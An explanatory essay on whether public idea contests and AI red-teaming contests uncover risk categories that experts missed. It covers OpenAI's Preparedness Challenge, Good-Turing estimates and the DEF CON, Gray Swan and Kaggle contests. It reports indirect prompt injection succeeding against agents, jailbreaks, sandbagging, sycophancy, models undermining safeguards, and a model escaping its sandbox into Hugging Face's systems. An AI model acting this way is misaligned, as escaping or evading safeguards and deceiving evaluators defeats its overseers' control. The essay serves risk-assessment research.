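# Can open idea contests discover risk categories that experts have missed?

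## What counts as a new risk category and how to tell whether one has been found

Organisations that manage dangerous technologies keep lists of risks, and they write tests and build safeguards only for the risks on those lists. They can look for missing risks by inviting the public to propose some and paying for the best proposals, or by questioning selected experts using a fixed procedure. Before judging whether a public contest can find risks that experts missed, we need to decide what counts as finding one.

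OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a good example of how closely the work follows the list. Its policy for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas of AI capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under the policy, OpenAI measures these capabilities in its new frontier models and does not release a model that crosses its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger. An earlier version also covered persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company stopped specifically evaluating its models' power to persuade, although recent models had already reached "medium" risk there. It kept its rules against political manipulation and continued to investigate misuse. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to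 meet Californian and European law, puts "harmful manipulation" back on a list, though the company still calls its approach exploratory.

OpenAI already knew about persuasion as a risk when it removed it from its list. The first version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, also set up a separate workstream to look for "unknown unknowns", or risks the company had not thought of. OpenAI also ran a public contest to find risks missing from its list.

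### The terms

A risk category is a distinct kind of harm, or route to harm, that would need its own test or safeguard. An instance is a single example of a category. For a family with a smoke alarm, a frayed toaster cable and a candle beside a curtain are both instances of fire risk, since the one alarm covers both. Carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler is another category, because a smoke alarm does not detect it and the family needs a second device. If the family has never heard of carbon monoxide, it is an unknown unknown, a problem that the people responsible do not know they are missing.

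Machine-learning researchers use "unknown unknown" more narrowly. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes a known unknown as an example on which a model is unsure, so its makers know to have a person check it, and an unknown unknown as one on which the model is confident and wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical case of an image classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. The classifier relies on colour, so it confidently labels a white dog a cat. A thousand photographs of white dogs could then yield a thousand errors, all in a single category, so the number of failures a contest reports doesn't show how many categories it found.

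An idea contest is an open call in which anyone may submit ideas and the organiser rewards the best. A school might ask every parent and pupil to name hazards on the walk to school, with a prize for the best answer. Structured expert elicitation means collecting judgments from selected experts by a fixed procedure. The school might ask six road engineers to answer privately, show them all the answers without names, let them debate, and then ask them to answer again. Experts who look for emerging dangers mostly use a related method called the horizon scan, a structured search for issues that few people yet recognise.

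### Three ways to miss a risk

Saying that experts missed a risk can mean three things. The risk may have been unimagined, meaning no expert had thought of it; unlisted, meaning some experts had thought of it but it was on no list; or ignored, meaning it was on a list but the people responsible did nothing about it. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment and management* (Aven, 2015) divides surprising disasters in nearly the same way: events unknown to everyone, events known to others but not to the assessors, and events the assessors judged too improbable to worry about.

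The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven contributed, gives the example of John, who drinks every day from a container of water that one day holds poison. If specialists elsewhere knew of the poison but John's risk analysts did not, the risk was unlisted. If the analysts considered that liquid and ruled it out by a physical argument that turned out not to apply, the risk was ignored. The association also gives an example from its own industry. Until about 1960, engineers accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and experiments supported them, but the experiments had used too little gas. Although the correct answer surprised a whole profession, this risk was also ignored, because people had considered it and wrongly ruled it out.

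A contest could help in all three situations, but in different ways. For unimagined risks, it gets more people thinking, though the judges must then recognise an idea that none of them has met before. For unlisted risks, it gives people who already know of a risk a way to report it. The entrant need not be original, only better placed than the people who keep the list, as a technician often is. Ignored risks are already known, but an entrant may bring an argument that reopens the case. If a hundred people independently submit the same dismissed danger, that is also some evidence that insiders dismissed it too fast. For the other two kinds of risk, duplicate entries only give the judges more to read. For years before September 2001, people had speculated about hijackers flying an airliner into a prominent target. A contest in 2000 that turned up this idea would not have found anything new,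 but it might still have been well worth holding.

### The five-part test

An idea counts as a newly found risk category only if it passes all of the following.

1. It was new to a named group of experts, in the sense that they had not already written it down.
2. It is plausible: one can trace a path from cause to harm.
3. The harm would be serious.
4. It differs in kind from the risks already on the list, so that the existing tests and safeguards would not cover it.
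5. Somebody took it up afterwards, for instance by building a test, paying for research or adding it to a list.

The first part of the test refers to a named group because a risk is new only relative to what a particular group knows. A risk that the people who maintain the list had never encountered may already be familiar to another group. A risk that the named group knew about but ignored fails the test, even if reviving it would be useful.

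OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is "net new" if nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI, so a risk can meet that condition and already be familiar to experts. Requiring measurability makes sense for a company that has to run evaluations on a schedule, but it would be a bad test of discovery, because a new idea for a risk will usually have no measure yet. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the requirement even as policy, because he thinks the approach of "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed. That may be too strong, but it is a fair reason not to demand a finished threat model from a contest entrant.

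The threshold for a serious risk varies considerably, even within one company. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI dropped persuasion, saying it did not fit the criteria. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Many ideas would meet one definition but not the other, so a verdict on a contest should state which threshold it uses.

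People will argue most over whether a risk differs in kind from known ones. OpenAI provides a clear example. It used to track one category called Model Autonomy but has since split it into three, partly because it measures self-improvement with different evaluations from those it uses for long-range autonomy and self-replication. Needing a separate test is therefore one reason to treat a risk as a separate category. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico is harder to classify. Every risk analyst in the industry knew about blowouts, but according to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, nobody had foreseen this combination of failures: a crew that misjudged pressure tests and overlooked signs of fluid entering the well, a diverter that could not carry off the gas, and a cutting valve that failed to seal. Whether that was a new category or an unlucky instance of an old one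 depends on whether guarding against the combination takes anything beyond guarding against each failure separately, and I doubt that engineers would all give the same answer.

Uptake is the roughest of the five, because good ideas can fail for lack of a sponsor and poor ones can catch on. An organisation that fears an information hazard, meaning harm from spreading true information, may act on a proposal without ever mentioning it. An organisation may also act because someone else had the same idea. Without uptake, though, the only evidence that an idea mattered would be the opinion of the judges who gave it the prize.

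### Two ways to measure novelty

The direct way to apply the first part of the test is to compare the submissions with a list that experts wrote before the contest and remove every match. The remaining submissions count as new relative to those experts. The weakness of this method is the list, because experts know more than they write down, some lists are secret, and an entry as broad as "cyberattacks" will match almost anything.

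The other way, which needs no expert list, is to count how often the submissions repeat each other. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, did this with 1,368 ideas for products and businesses from five groups of students. They gave raters lists of about 80 ideas, asked them to group the similar ones and then mark those that were essentially identical, and pooled the answers.

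The two measures can give opposite results, since many entrants may propose a danger that appears on no expert list, and only one may propose a danger that tops every list. Rarity isn't a sign of quality either. Kornish and Ulrich found that students' ideas tended to get *higher* ratings from their peers when they resembled many other ideas than when they were distinctive. This finding doesn't transfer directly to risks, because a need that many people notice is a good market, while a danger that many people notice is probably already on the list. But it is still a reason not to reward oddity for its own sake.

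### Estimating what remains unseen

Counting repeats is better suited to a different question: how much is still out there? The quantity of interest is the missing mass, the probability that the next submission belongs to a category not yet seen. The standard estimate comes from Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, who was writing about animals in a random sample and credited the key formula to Alan Turing. It is now known as the Good-Turing estimate:

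missing mass ≈ (number of categories seen exactly once) ÷ (total number of submissions)

This works because we can treat a submission drawn at random as if it were the next one to arrive, and check whether its category appears among the rest. The drawn submission's category is missing from the rest only when no other submission shares it, and the chance of drawing such a submission is exactly the fraction above.

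Suppose a contest draws 200 submissions. Of these, 140 fall into one category, 40 fall into ten other categories with at least two submissions each, and 20 are each the only one in their category. The organisers have seen 31 categories, and 90% of the submissions share a category with at least one other. The estimated chance that the next submission opens a new category is still 20/200, or 10%. Another hundred submissions from the same crowd might bring up to about ten new categories.

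Estimates like the 10% run slightly high on average, because some categories that came up only once are fairly common and did so by chance. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. After 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%. They recommend the estimate as a conservative bound for deciding when to release software, but it is conservative only on average. In the same simulation, it reached or exceeded the true figure in just 53% of samples.

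The estimate from a single sample can be further off than that small average gap suggests. An appendix to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound from McAllester and Ortiz that holds however common or rare the categories are. For 200 submissions and 95% confidence, the bound is plus or minus 36 percentage points. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, but the difference between 10% and 13% is still too small to rely on. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) stress in *Rarity of Singletons Matters* that the problem is worse with smaller samples. In their worked example, a language model answers one question fifteen times and three of the answers appear only once, which gives an estimate of 20%. If one of those three had matched a common answer, the estimate would have been 13%.

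A deeper limit is that the estimate applies only to the source of the samples. Software testers already use the method this way. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how Böhme treated a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of generated inputs, as an ecologist collecting species. The estimate then gives the chance that the fuzzer's next input exposes something unseen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the same fraction, computed from users' reports, applies to what users will run into. Computed from contest entries, it applies to what the next entrant will send. If all the entrants have read the same three news stories, the estimate can fall towards zero while most of the possible risks remain unexplored. Kornish and Ulrich note that schoolchildren inventing surgical instruments would produce a different set of ideas from surgeons. Contest entries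 also aren't a random sample, because people copy each other, follow the organiser's examples and send in several ideas at once.

The estimate also doesn't measure whether the unseen categories matter. For software defects, frequency is at least part of importance, since a defect on the sign-in screen affects more users than ten behind an obscure menu. In a contest, frequency reflects only how readily entrants think of an idea. A category that one entrant in a thousand would think of adds 0.1% to the missing mass whether it is a nuisance or a catastrophe. Seeing a category once also doesn't mean it is adequately covered. For this reason, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies this reasoning to deployed machine-learning systems, counts situations with too few examples as blind spots, along with those that have none.

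Finally, the answer depends on how finely one draws the categories. One of Kornish and Ulrich's sets contained 311 ideas from students for classroom technology. When two ideas counted as identical if half the raters who saw the pair said so, 78 ideas matched no other. When 70% of the raters had to agree, that number rose to 213. Using the formula, the chance that the next idea is new is 25% with the first count and 68% with the second. Kornish and Ulrich also counted the unique ideas in the set, merging a group into one idea only where every member matched every other, and got 216 with the lower threshold and 271 with the higher one.

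The estimate for the invented contest depends just as much on how the sorters group submissions. It would rise from 10% to 40% if a strict sorter decided that 60 of the 140 submissions in the big theme were each one of a kind, and fall to zero if a lenient sorter put the 20 one-of-a-kind submissions into existing themes. Under the definition of a risk category, sorters should split two ideas only if each would need its own test or safeguard, and they have to adopt this rule before they open the first submission.

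## OpenAI's public call for unlisted risks

In October 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Preparedness to track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from its models. In the same announcement it invited the public to suggest dangers that the team might overlook. OpenAI had already identified four risk areas: individualized persuasion; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; and "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model that copies itself and keeps itself running. OpenAI said the contest, called the Preparedness Challenge, was meant to find "less obvious areas of concern" and to recruit people for the team.

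Up to ten entrants could each win $25,000 in API credits. The credits pay for using OpenAI's models in one's own software, so the prize was worth most to people already building with them. OpenAI also promised to publish novel ideas and look for job candidates among the top contenders. Entries closed on 31 December 2023.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI told entrants to imagine they were a malicious actor with unrestricted access to its models for transcribing speech, producing speech, interpreting images and generating them. They had to describe "the most unique, while still being probable, potentially catastrophic misuse of the model". The form allowed 20 words for one answer, 100 for another and three pages for a linked PDF. Entrants then had to imagine they had joined the Preparedness team and write two more answers of up to 450 words in total, which made the form about as much a job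 application as a call for ideas.

The wording limited what the contest could find. Entrants had to think as attackers, which ruled out accidents, slow damage to society, and harm that a model causes unprompted. They could also stay inside the four announced areas, so this was not strictly a call for unlisted risks. OpenAI's only example was an attacker using AI to talk workers at an infrastructure site into compromising its systems. That is social engineering (manipulating people into giving access they should refuse), which OpenAI classed under persuasion, one of the four areas.

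On 18 December, two weeks before the contest closed, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which included a workstream for unknown unknowns that OpenAI later said the contest was part of. In principle, an outsider's idea could now be added to the company's list of risk categories, which OpenAI admitted was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The Preparedness team was responsible for arguing for new categories in a monthly report. An internal Safety Advisory Group would weigh each case, the company's leadership would decide, and the board could overrule the leadership.

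OpenAI's sample scorecard also had a row for unknown unknowns, with an illustrative risk level of "low" both before and after safeguards. OpenAI supplied sample tests for each of the four tracked categories but none for this row. Nobody can test a model for a danger they haven't thought of, so a "low" rating here could mean only that nobody had recently found a new one.

### The entries and the winners

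OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, scale of potential damage and clarity. It said the best ones included proofs of concept and explained why the scheme worked better with AI.

Roughly 70% of the entrants emphasised persuasion risks such as online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. Persuasion was the first area listed in the launch announcement, and OpenAI's only example also concerned it. The contest's redundancy, the share of submissions that repeat each other or a known category, was therefore at least about 70%.

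The judges seem to have filtered out most of this repetition. If they had drawn nine winners at random, about six would have been about persuasion. None of the nine published titles mentions radicalisation, polarisation or political influence, and only the one on blackmail and scams is close to those topics. The uniqueness criterion probably explains much of this, so the repetition mainly made more work for the people who had to read the entries. OpenAI didn't say how many themes came up only once, so nobody outside the company can estimate the missing mass.

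### How new the winners were

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) listed possible misuses of AI five years before the contest. The report grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It is a good comparison for the contest because three of its 26 authors worked at OpenAI and it covered only deliberate misuse, over about the next five years.

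In the table, a close match means Brundage and colleagues had described essentially the same misuse, and a partial match means they had described the same sort of attack on a different target. OpenAI published only a title and a name for each winner, so some themes could belong to different areas depending on the method the entrant had in mind.

| Winning theme | Nearest of the four announced risk areas | Nearest threat in Brundage and colleagues |
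|---|---|---|
| Ransomware: attacks that break computers and demand payment | Cybersecurity | Close: a ransomware epidemic |
| Prompt injection: feeding a model instructions that draw out dangerous responses | Cybersecurity | Close: attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems |
| Choosing targets for blackmail and scams | Individualized persuasion | Close: ranking victims by wealth and willingness to pay |
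| Finding private information in public settings | None | Close: automated surveillance of images, audio and bulk data |
| Causing plane crashes through radio interference | Cybersecurity | Partial: attacks on machines that software controls, such as driverless cars |
| Interfering with a patient's medical dosage | Cybersecurity, probably | Partial: attacks on machines that software controls |
| Impeding people's access to medical care | Unclear | Partial: swamping an online service so that real users cannot reach it |
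| Reverse-engineering classified or sensitive information | Unclear | Partial: analysis of bulk data |
| Precipitating a financial crisis in a strategically important country | Unclear | None among its scenarios or in its chapters on security |

Four of the nine themes look new compared with OpenAI's own four areas, but only the financial crisis is also missing from the 2018 report. Most of the four look new only because OpenAI's list was short. It was meant for catastrophes, so it left out ordinary invasions of privacy.

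The ransomware entry most clearly repeats an earlier idea. Brundage and colleagues had imagined a program that infects hundreds of millions of devices and extracts €300 each from tens of millions of people. They also expected criminals to use AI to process payments and talk to victims. OpenAI had touched on the theme of reverse-engineering secrets too, in its December 2023 framework, which briefly mentioned the "targeted distillation of confidential information" as something even a low-risk model might help an attacker do.

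The weakest matches are in finance and medicine, and the Oxford workshop had advertised no expertise in either. Brundage and colleagues warned that they had not foreseen every misuse people would invent, and they recommended bringing more kinds of specialists into the discussion. An open contest is one way to do that, though inviting specialists in finance and medicine to the next workshop would cost less.

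OpenAI said that the exercise "helped us surface new types of risk". This is easy to believe if "types" means new scenarios for its testers to try, but the nine titles contain at most one candidate for a new risk category.

OpenAI would have had trouble finding a new category in almost any collection of misuses because of how it had built its list. It had looked for a minimal set of "tripwires", meaning capabilities that a model would need before any catastrophe the company could reasonably envision. The contest collected harms, and different harms can depend on the same capability. For example, an attacker might cause both a plane crash and a hospital failure by breaking into computers, so one cybersecurity test might cover both. A failure to find new categories could therefore mean that the list was well made, or that its categories were so broad that nothing could count as missing. Deciding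 between these explanations would require checking, for each idea, whether a model could pass the existing tests and still make the harm much easier to cause.

A financial crisis might be such a case. OpenAI's persuasion scale compared a model's output with a low-quality article, then typical human writing such as an op-ed, and then the influence of a "country-wide change agent". Testing whether a text changes one reader's mind would be little help in assessing a panic, because people in a panic react to what they expect others to do. The winning scheme therefore needed its own test if it depended on a panic, but not if it depended on breaking into banks. The medical entries raise a milder doubt, because OpenAI's "high" level for cybersecurity referred to well-defended targets, and a hospital may not be one.

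OpenAI may have received better ideas than it published. Even if "hundreds" meant only 200, about 60 entrants emphasised something other than persuasion. The published list omits one winner, since OpenAI announced ten and named nine. A careful company might withhold the most original entry, because a workable attack plan is an information hazard. The judges may also have rejected good ideas. They rewarded proofs of concept, which favoured misuses that people could already demonstrate in 2023 over those that would require later models.

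Nobody outside OpenAI can rule this out, which is a reason to withhold judgment on the unpublished entries. But it doesn't support the claim that the contest found new categories. If an unpublished entry had revealed a danger that needed its own test, later versions of the framework would probably show some trace of it, even without credit.

### What became of the ideas

OpenAI first changed the framework in April 2025, as Axios reported, almost sixteen months after unveiling it. OpenAI therefore added no contest theme to the list before then.

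No new category joined the tracked list in April 2025 either. Alongside its three tracked categories, OpenAI introduced five "research categories", which it studies but doesn't yet put through the full procedure. Long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, and nuclear and radiological threats came from older categories. The other two were sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on safety tests than in real use, and models undermining their own safeguards. Both concern what a model may do by itself, but the contest had asked only how malicious people might misuse one.

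OpenAI explained the update by citing its own threat modelling and testing, outside consultations, other researchers' publications and other companies' frameworks, but not the contest. It may still have used the winning entries to design tests within its existing categories, as it had said it would, but such tests would not change the list of categories.

In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, the theme most entrants had chosen, as a category in its framework. In 2023 it had graded persuasion on four levels, the highest being a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The company argued in 2025 that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it now deals with persuasion partly through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave) and partly by limiting the use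 of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. The research category for long-range autonomy still covers some persuasion, because it includes models that could carry out a severe attack without human direction, including any social engineering the attack requires.

The 70% is weak evidence against this decision. The prompt had suggested the subject to entrants, so their agreement does little to show that insiders were underrating it. The entrants were also proposing dangers, and had no reason to check whether persuasion would meet a threshold that OpenAI published more than a year later.

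OpenAI does not appear to have repeated the call. Its 2025 contest asked people to find flaws in a particular model, although Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* also describes that contest as crowdsourcing the discovery of "unknown unknowns".

### How developers look for unlisted risks now

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI chooses risk categories through what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research and, "where appropriate", on academics, independent experts, the US government and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI reviews the tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant. In 2023, it had promised to search continually for unknown categories and had assigned a named team to report every month. The 2025 process requires less of the company, and the outside sources it lists are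 all experts, companies or officials.

European rules have since begun to require some companies to look for unlisted risks. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four specified risks (CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and run a process for identifying other "systemic" risks. A sample framework for developers from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines systemic risks broadly enough that they would include a financial crisis. Its definition covers large-scale harm to people's health, safety or basic rights, to public security, or to society as a whole.

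OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the code. The framework describes the search for systemic risks in almost the same words as OpenAI's 2025 assessment, but adds the European Commission to the bodies whose views OpenAI may consider. The search produced only the four risk categories that the code already specifies. OpenAI may be looking further elsewhere, since OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

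The definitions also limit the duty, since METR's sample framework covers only harms that a model could "reasonably foreseeably" cause, and OpenAI's covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. It is hard to see how a company could breach such a duty by missing a danger that nobody had imagined, but it could more easily do so by missing an unlisted one that outsiders had already described.

OpenAI says it may learn of a safety incident from the public, through support tickets or external reporting forms, as well as from the press, regulators, its own staff and automated monitoring. It then looks for the root cause, which can reveal a new risk category, but only after an incident or near miss, whereas the contest asked for harms that had not yet happened.

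OpenAI had such an incident in mid-2026, when an unreleased model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "for AI, you should expect the unexpected" and explained that OpenAI had not monitored the model because it underestimated what the model could do.

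Yet OpenAI had foreseen this kind of danger, warning in its 2025 framework that a model skilled at hacking and able to act alone might get past sandboxing, the practice of running software in a sealed-off environment. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had left out some other work in which models used tools. OpenAI had therefore come closer to ignoring a known risk than to overlooking an unlisted one. A contest for new categories would probably not have helped prevent the failure, though an entrant with a good argument might have persuaded the company to extend its monitoring.

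It is less clear than in 2023 who at OpenAI would take up a proposal for a new risk category. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team and divided its work by subject. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the division of work is not in dispute. OpenAI said that separate leaders handle cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and that all of them report to the head of safety. These risks are already on the list, and nobody below the head of safety seems to be responsible for a danger that fits none of the three subjects.

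OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework and intended to involve outside organisations. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it first placed a model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity.

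## Public contests to find new failures in AI models

Entrants to the Preparedness Challenge described misuses they had imagined, and OpenAI's judges had to estimate whether each one would work. Other contests give entrants a working model and ask them to make it fail, which is called red teaming. Public red teaming brings in people who try things a company's own staff would not, and the judges can check a failure by repeating it. Whether such a contest can find a new risk category depends a great deal on who decides what counts as a failure.

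The instructions for a red-teaming exercise can change its results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a bare request to make the AI behave badly to a full taxonomy of harms. They then had one language model attack five target models 22,500 times, varying only the instructions. Naming a different kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as switching to a different target model (about 1.31). They conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". The experiment used models as attackers and counted successful attacks, so it doesn't show which instructions would lead people to new kinds of failure.

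Four contests held between 2022 and 2025 gave entrants very different amounts of freedom. One of them, at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas, ran twice under different rules.

| Contest | What the organisers fixed | What entrants decided |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, 2025 | 44 harmful behaviours and a test for each | How to bring the behaviour about |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 21 tasks | How to complete the task, and sometimes its subject |
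| DEF CON, 2024 | A document describing the model | Which claim in the document to disprove |
| OpenAI on Kaggle, 2025 | The model, nine suggested topics and a scoring scale | What the failure was |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–23 | One symptom: larger models do worse | Which task produces the symptom |

### Failures chosen in advance

Gray Swan, a security company, hosted the most tightly specified contest in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sponsored it with several AI companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an AI agent (a model that can use software tools to act for somebody), a forbidden behaviour and detailed criteria for success. The behaviours fell into four categories: leaking confidential information, adopting goals that conflict with the agent's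 rules, producing prohibited content, and taking prohibited actions. An automated judge gave quick verdicts, and human experts reviewed appeals.

The organisers divided $171,800 in prizes among the entrants who succeeded most often, fastest or first. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and entrants produced all 44 target behaviours. The most effective approach was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page. It worked in 27% of sessions, compared with 6% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

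These results are informative only about the 44 behaviours. An entrant who got an agent to do something harmful that nobody had foreseen would have scored no points, because no scenario had a criterion for it. All 62,000 successes fall into four categories, with many in each, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 0/62,000. The estimate would be zero even if a hundred unknown categories existed, because the rules exclude them.

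The contest could still reveal a new way to trigger one of the listed behaviours, and the organisers later sorted the successful attacks into families. But the prizes did little to encourage entrants to invent new attacks, because they could climb the leaderboard by adapting one working attack to other scenarios. Some attacks needed hardly any changes.

The contest worked well as a measurement. It showed that developers had not dealt with risks already on their lists, and that more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The organisers also turned 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark. Most agents, including some from outside the contest, broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 tries.

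The first public contest at DEF CON, in August 2023, also specified in advance which failures participants should look for. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence ran it on models from eight developers, and Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among them. The organisers' summary, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, describes 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make an arithmetic mistake or invent a US law. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

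ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports success rates of 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for invented geography and 45% for legal misinformation. These rates indicate which known failures were easy to produce.

One task did require novelty. For "unknown prompt injection", entrants had to get a harmful response without using any technique on a handout. This task drew 678 conversations, about 4% of the total, while the companion task of copying a known technique drew slightly fewer, at 643. Other contests could borrow the simple rule of giving entrants a list of what is already known and not rewarding them for repeating it. Here, though, entrants could find only new techniques within a category that the organisers had already named.

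The finding least tied to the tasks came from reading the conversations afterwards. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' conclusion that ordinary users may accidentally steer a model into telling them what they want to hear by mentioning their preferences. This can happen without an attacker, so most of the tasks would not have caught it as an accidental failure. Researchers already knew about this tendency, which they call sycophancy.

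### A bounty on the model's description

In 2024 the DEF CON organisers let entrants choose what kind of failure to look for. Entrants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a second model meant to block harmful requests and answers. They received a model card, a document stating what a model is for and how well it performs, and had to show that the system did not match it. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part and filed 200 reports in two days. A panel that included the institute's own staff judged whether each flaw was important, well supported and inconsistent with the card, and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 pool.

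Although entrants were free to choose what to report, the panel most often rejected reports for giving another example of a known failure instead of evidence of a systematic flaw. Most entrants were hackers, so they looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure. Entrants responded by mass-producing jailbreaks, and by evening the panel had stopped paying $50 for them.

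The small payments also did some good. One security engineer first submitted single examples and was frustrated when the panel refused them. The $50 payments helped him, but he was frustrated again when jailbreaks stopped earning them. He eventually won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. That is a judgement about one man, but it suggests that a contest may have to pay for some repetition while entrants learn what the judges want.

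A policy researcher won the prize for the best single submission, and he describes how in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He began with a jailbreak too, then realised that the real target was the model card. The card did not mention legal advice, so he asked the model about laws that did not exist, and the model described them. The judges asked him for 20 different prompts to show that the failure was systematic. They then changed the card, and he argues that he had shown that the model was unsuitable for a whole class of uses.

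This was the event's best candidate for a new category, and it easily passes the test of uptake but fails the test of novelty. Getting a model to invent a US law had been one of the 21 set tasks at DEF CON the year before, and a public database of AI incidents already included two cases of lawyers who had filed court papers citing invented cases. McGregor and colleagues add that other documentation for the model, which entrants had not seen, already advised against using it for legal advice. The contest had found a gap in one document, which was useful to the model's users, but the model's makers learned little from it.

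The judges' knowledge also limited what the contest could find. On the second day the organisers required submissions in English, because the panel had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. Yet safeguards can be much weaker in other languages. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) reports one comparison from a public contest in Singapore in which entrants needed 1.09 hours to extract protected information in English and no time at all in Khmer. McGregor and colleagues suspect that they could judge every report at DEF CON partly because the hackers had such similar backgrounds. A more varied crowd is the most promising source of unfamiliar failures, but it would need more varied judges, which would make the contest more expensive.

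### OpenAI's contest for unreported failures

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone can download and run, in August 2025, it held a contest to find previously unreported harmful behaviour in the model. The contest ran on Kaggle, a data-science competition platform. Each entrant or team had three weeks to submit up to five issues, with a reproducible report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming* (2025). The ten winners received $50,000 each. More than 5,900 people signed up and over 600 entries came in, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

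The rules in Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025), *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, gave a novelty score of 0 to a duplicate, 1 to a simple variation, 5 to a substantially new pathway and 10 to a "breakthrough class of vulnerability". This scale roughly distinguishes new instances from new categories, and the judges were well placed to apply it, since they came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the safety group Apollo Research, among others. But they also scored each issue on severity, breadth, reproducibility and methodological insight. If they weighted all five scores equally, an exact duplicate could in principle earn 40 points out of 50. A new category that its discoverer could not yet reproduce would be unlikely to score as high.

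OpenAI also suggested nine topics, all of them known concerns, including deception, sabotage, leaking data and sandbagging (here, hiding true abilities during evaluations). Weedon (2025) objects in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the company asked for new vulnerabilities without making clear which ones it already knew about. Without a list of known vulnerabilities, entrants cannot avoid submitting duplicates, and outsiders cannot check whether a winning entry was new.

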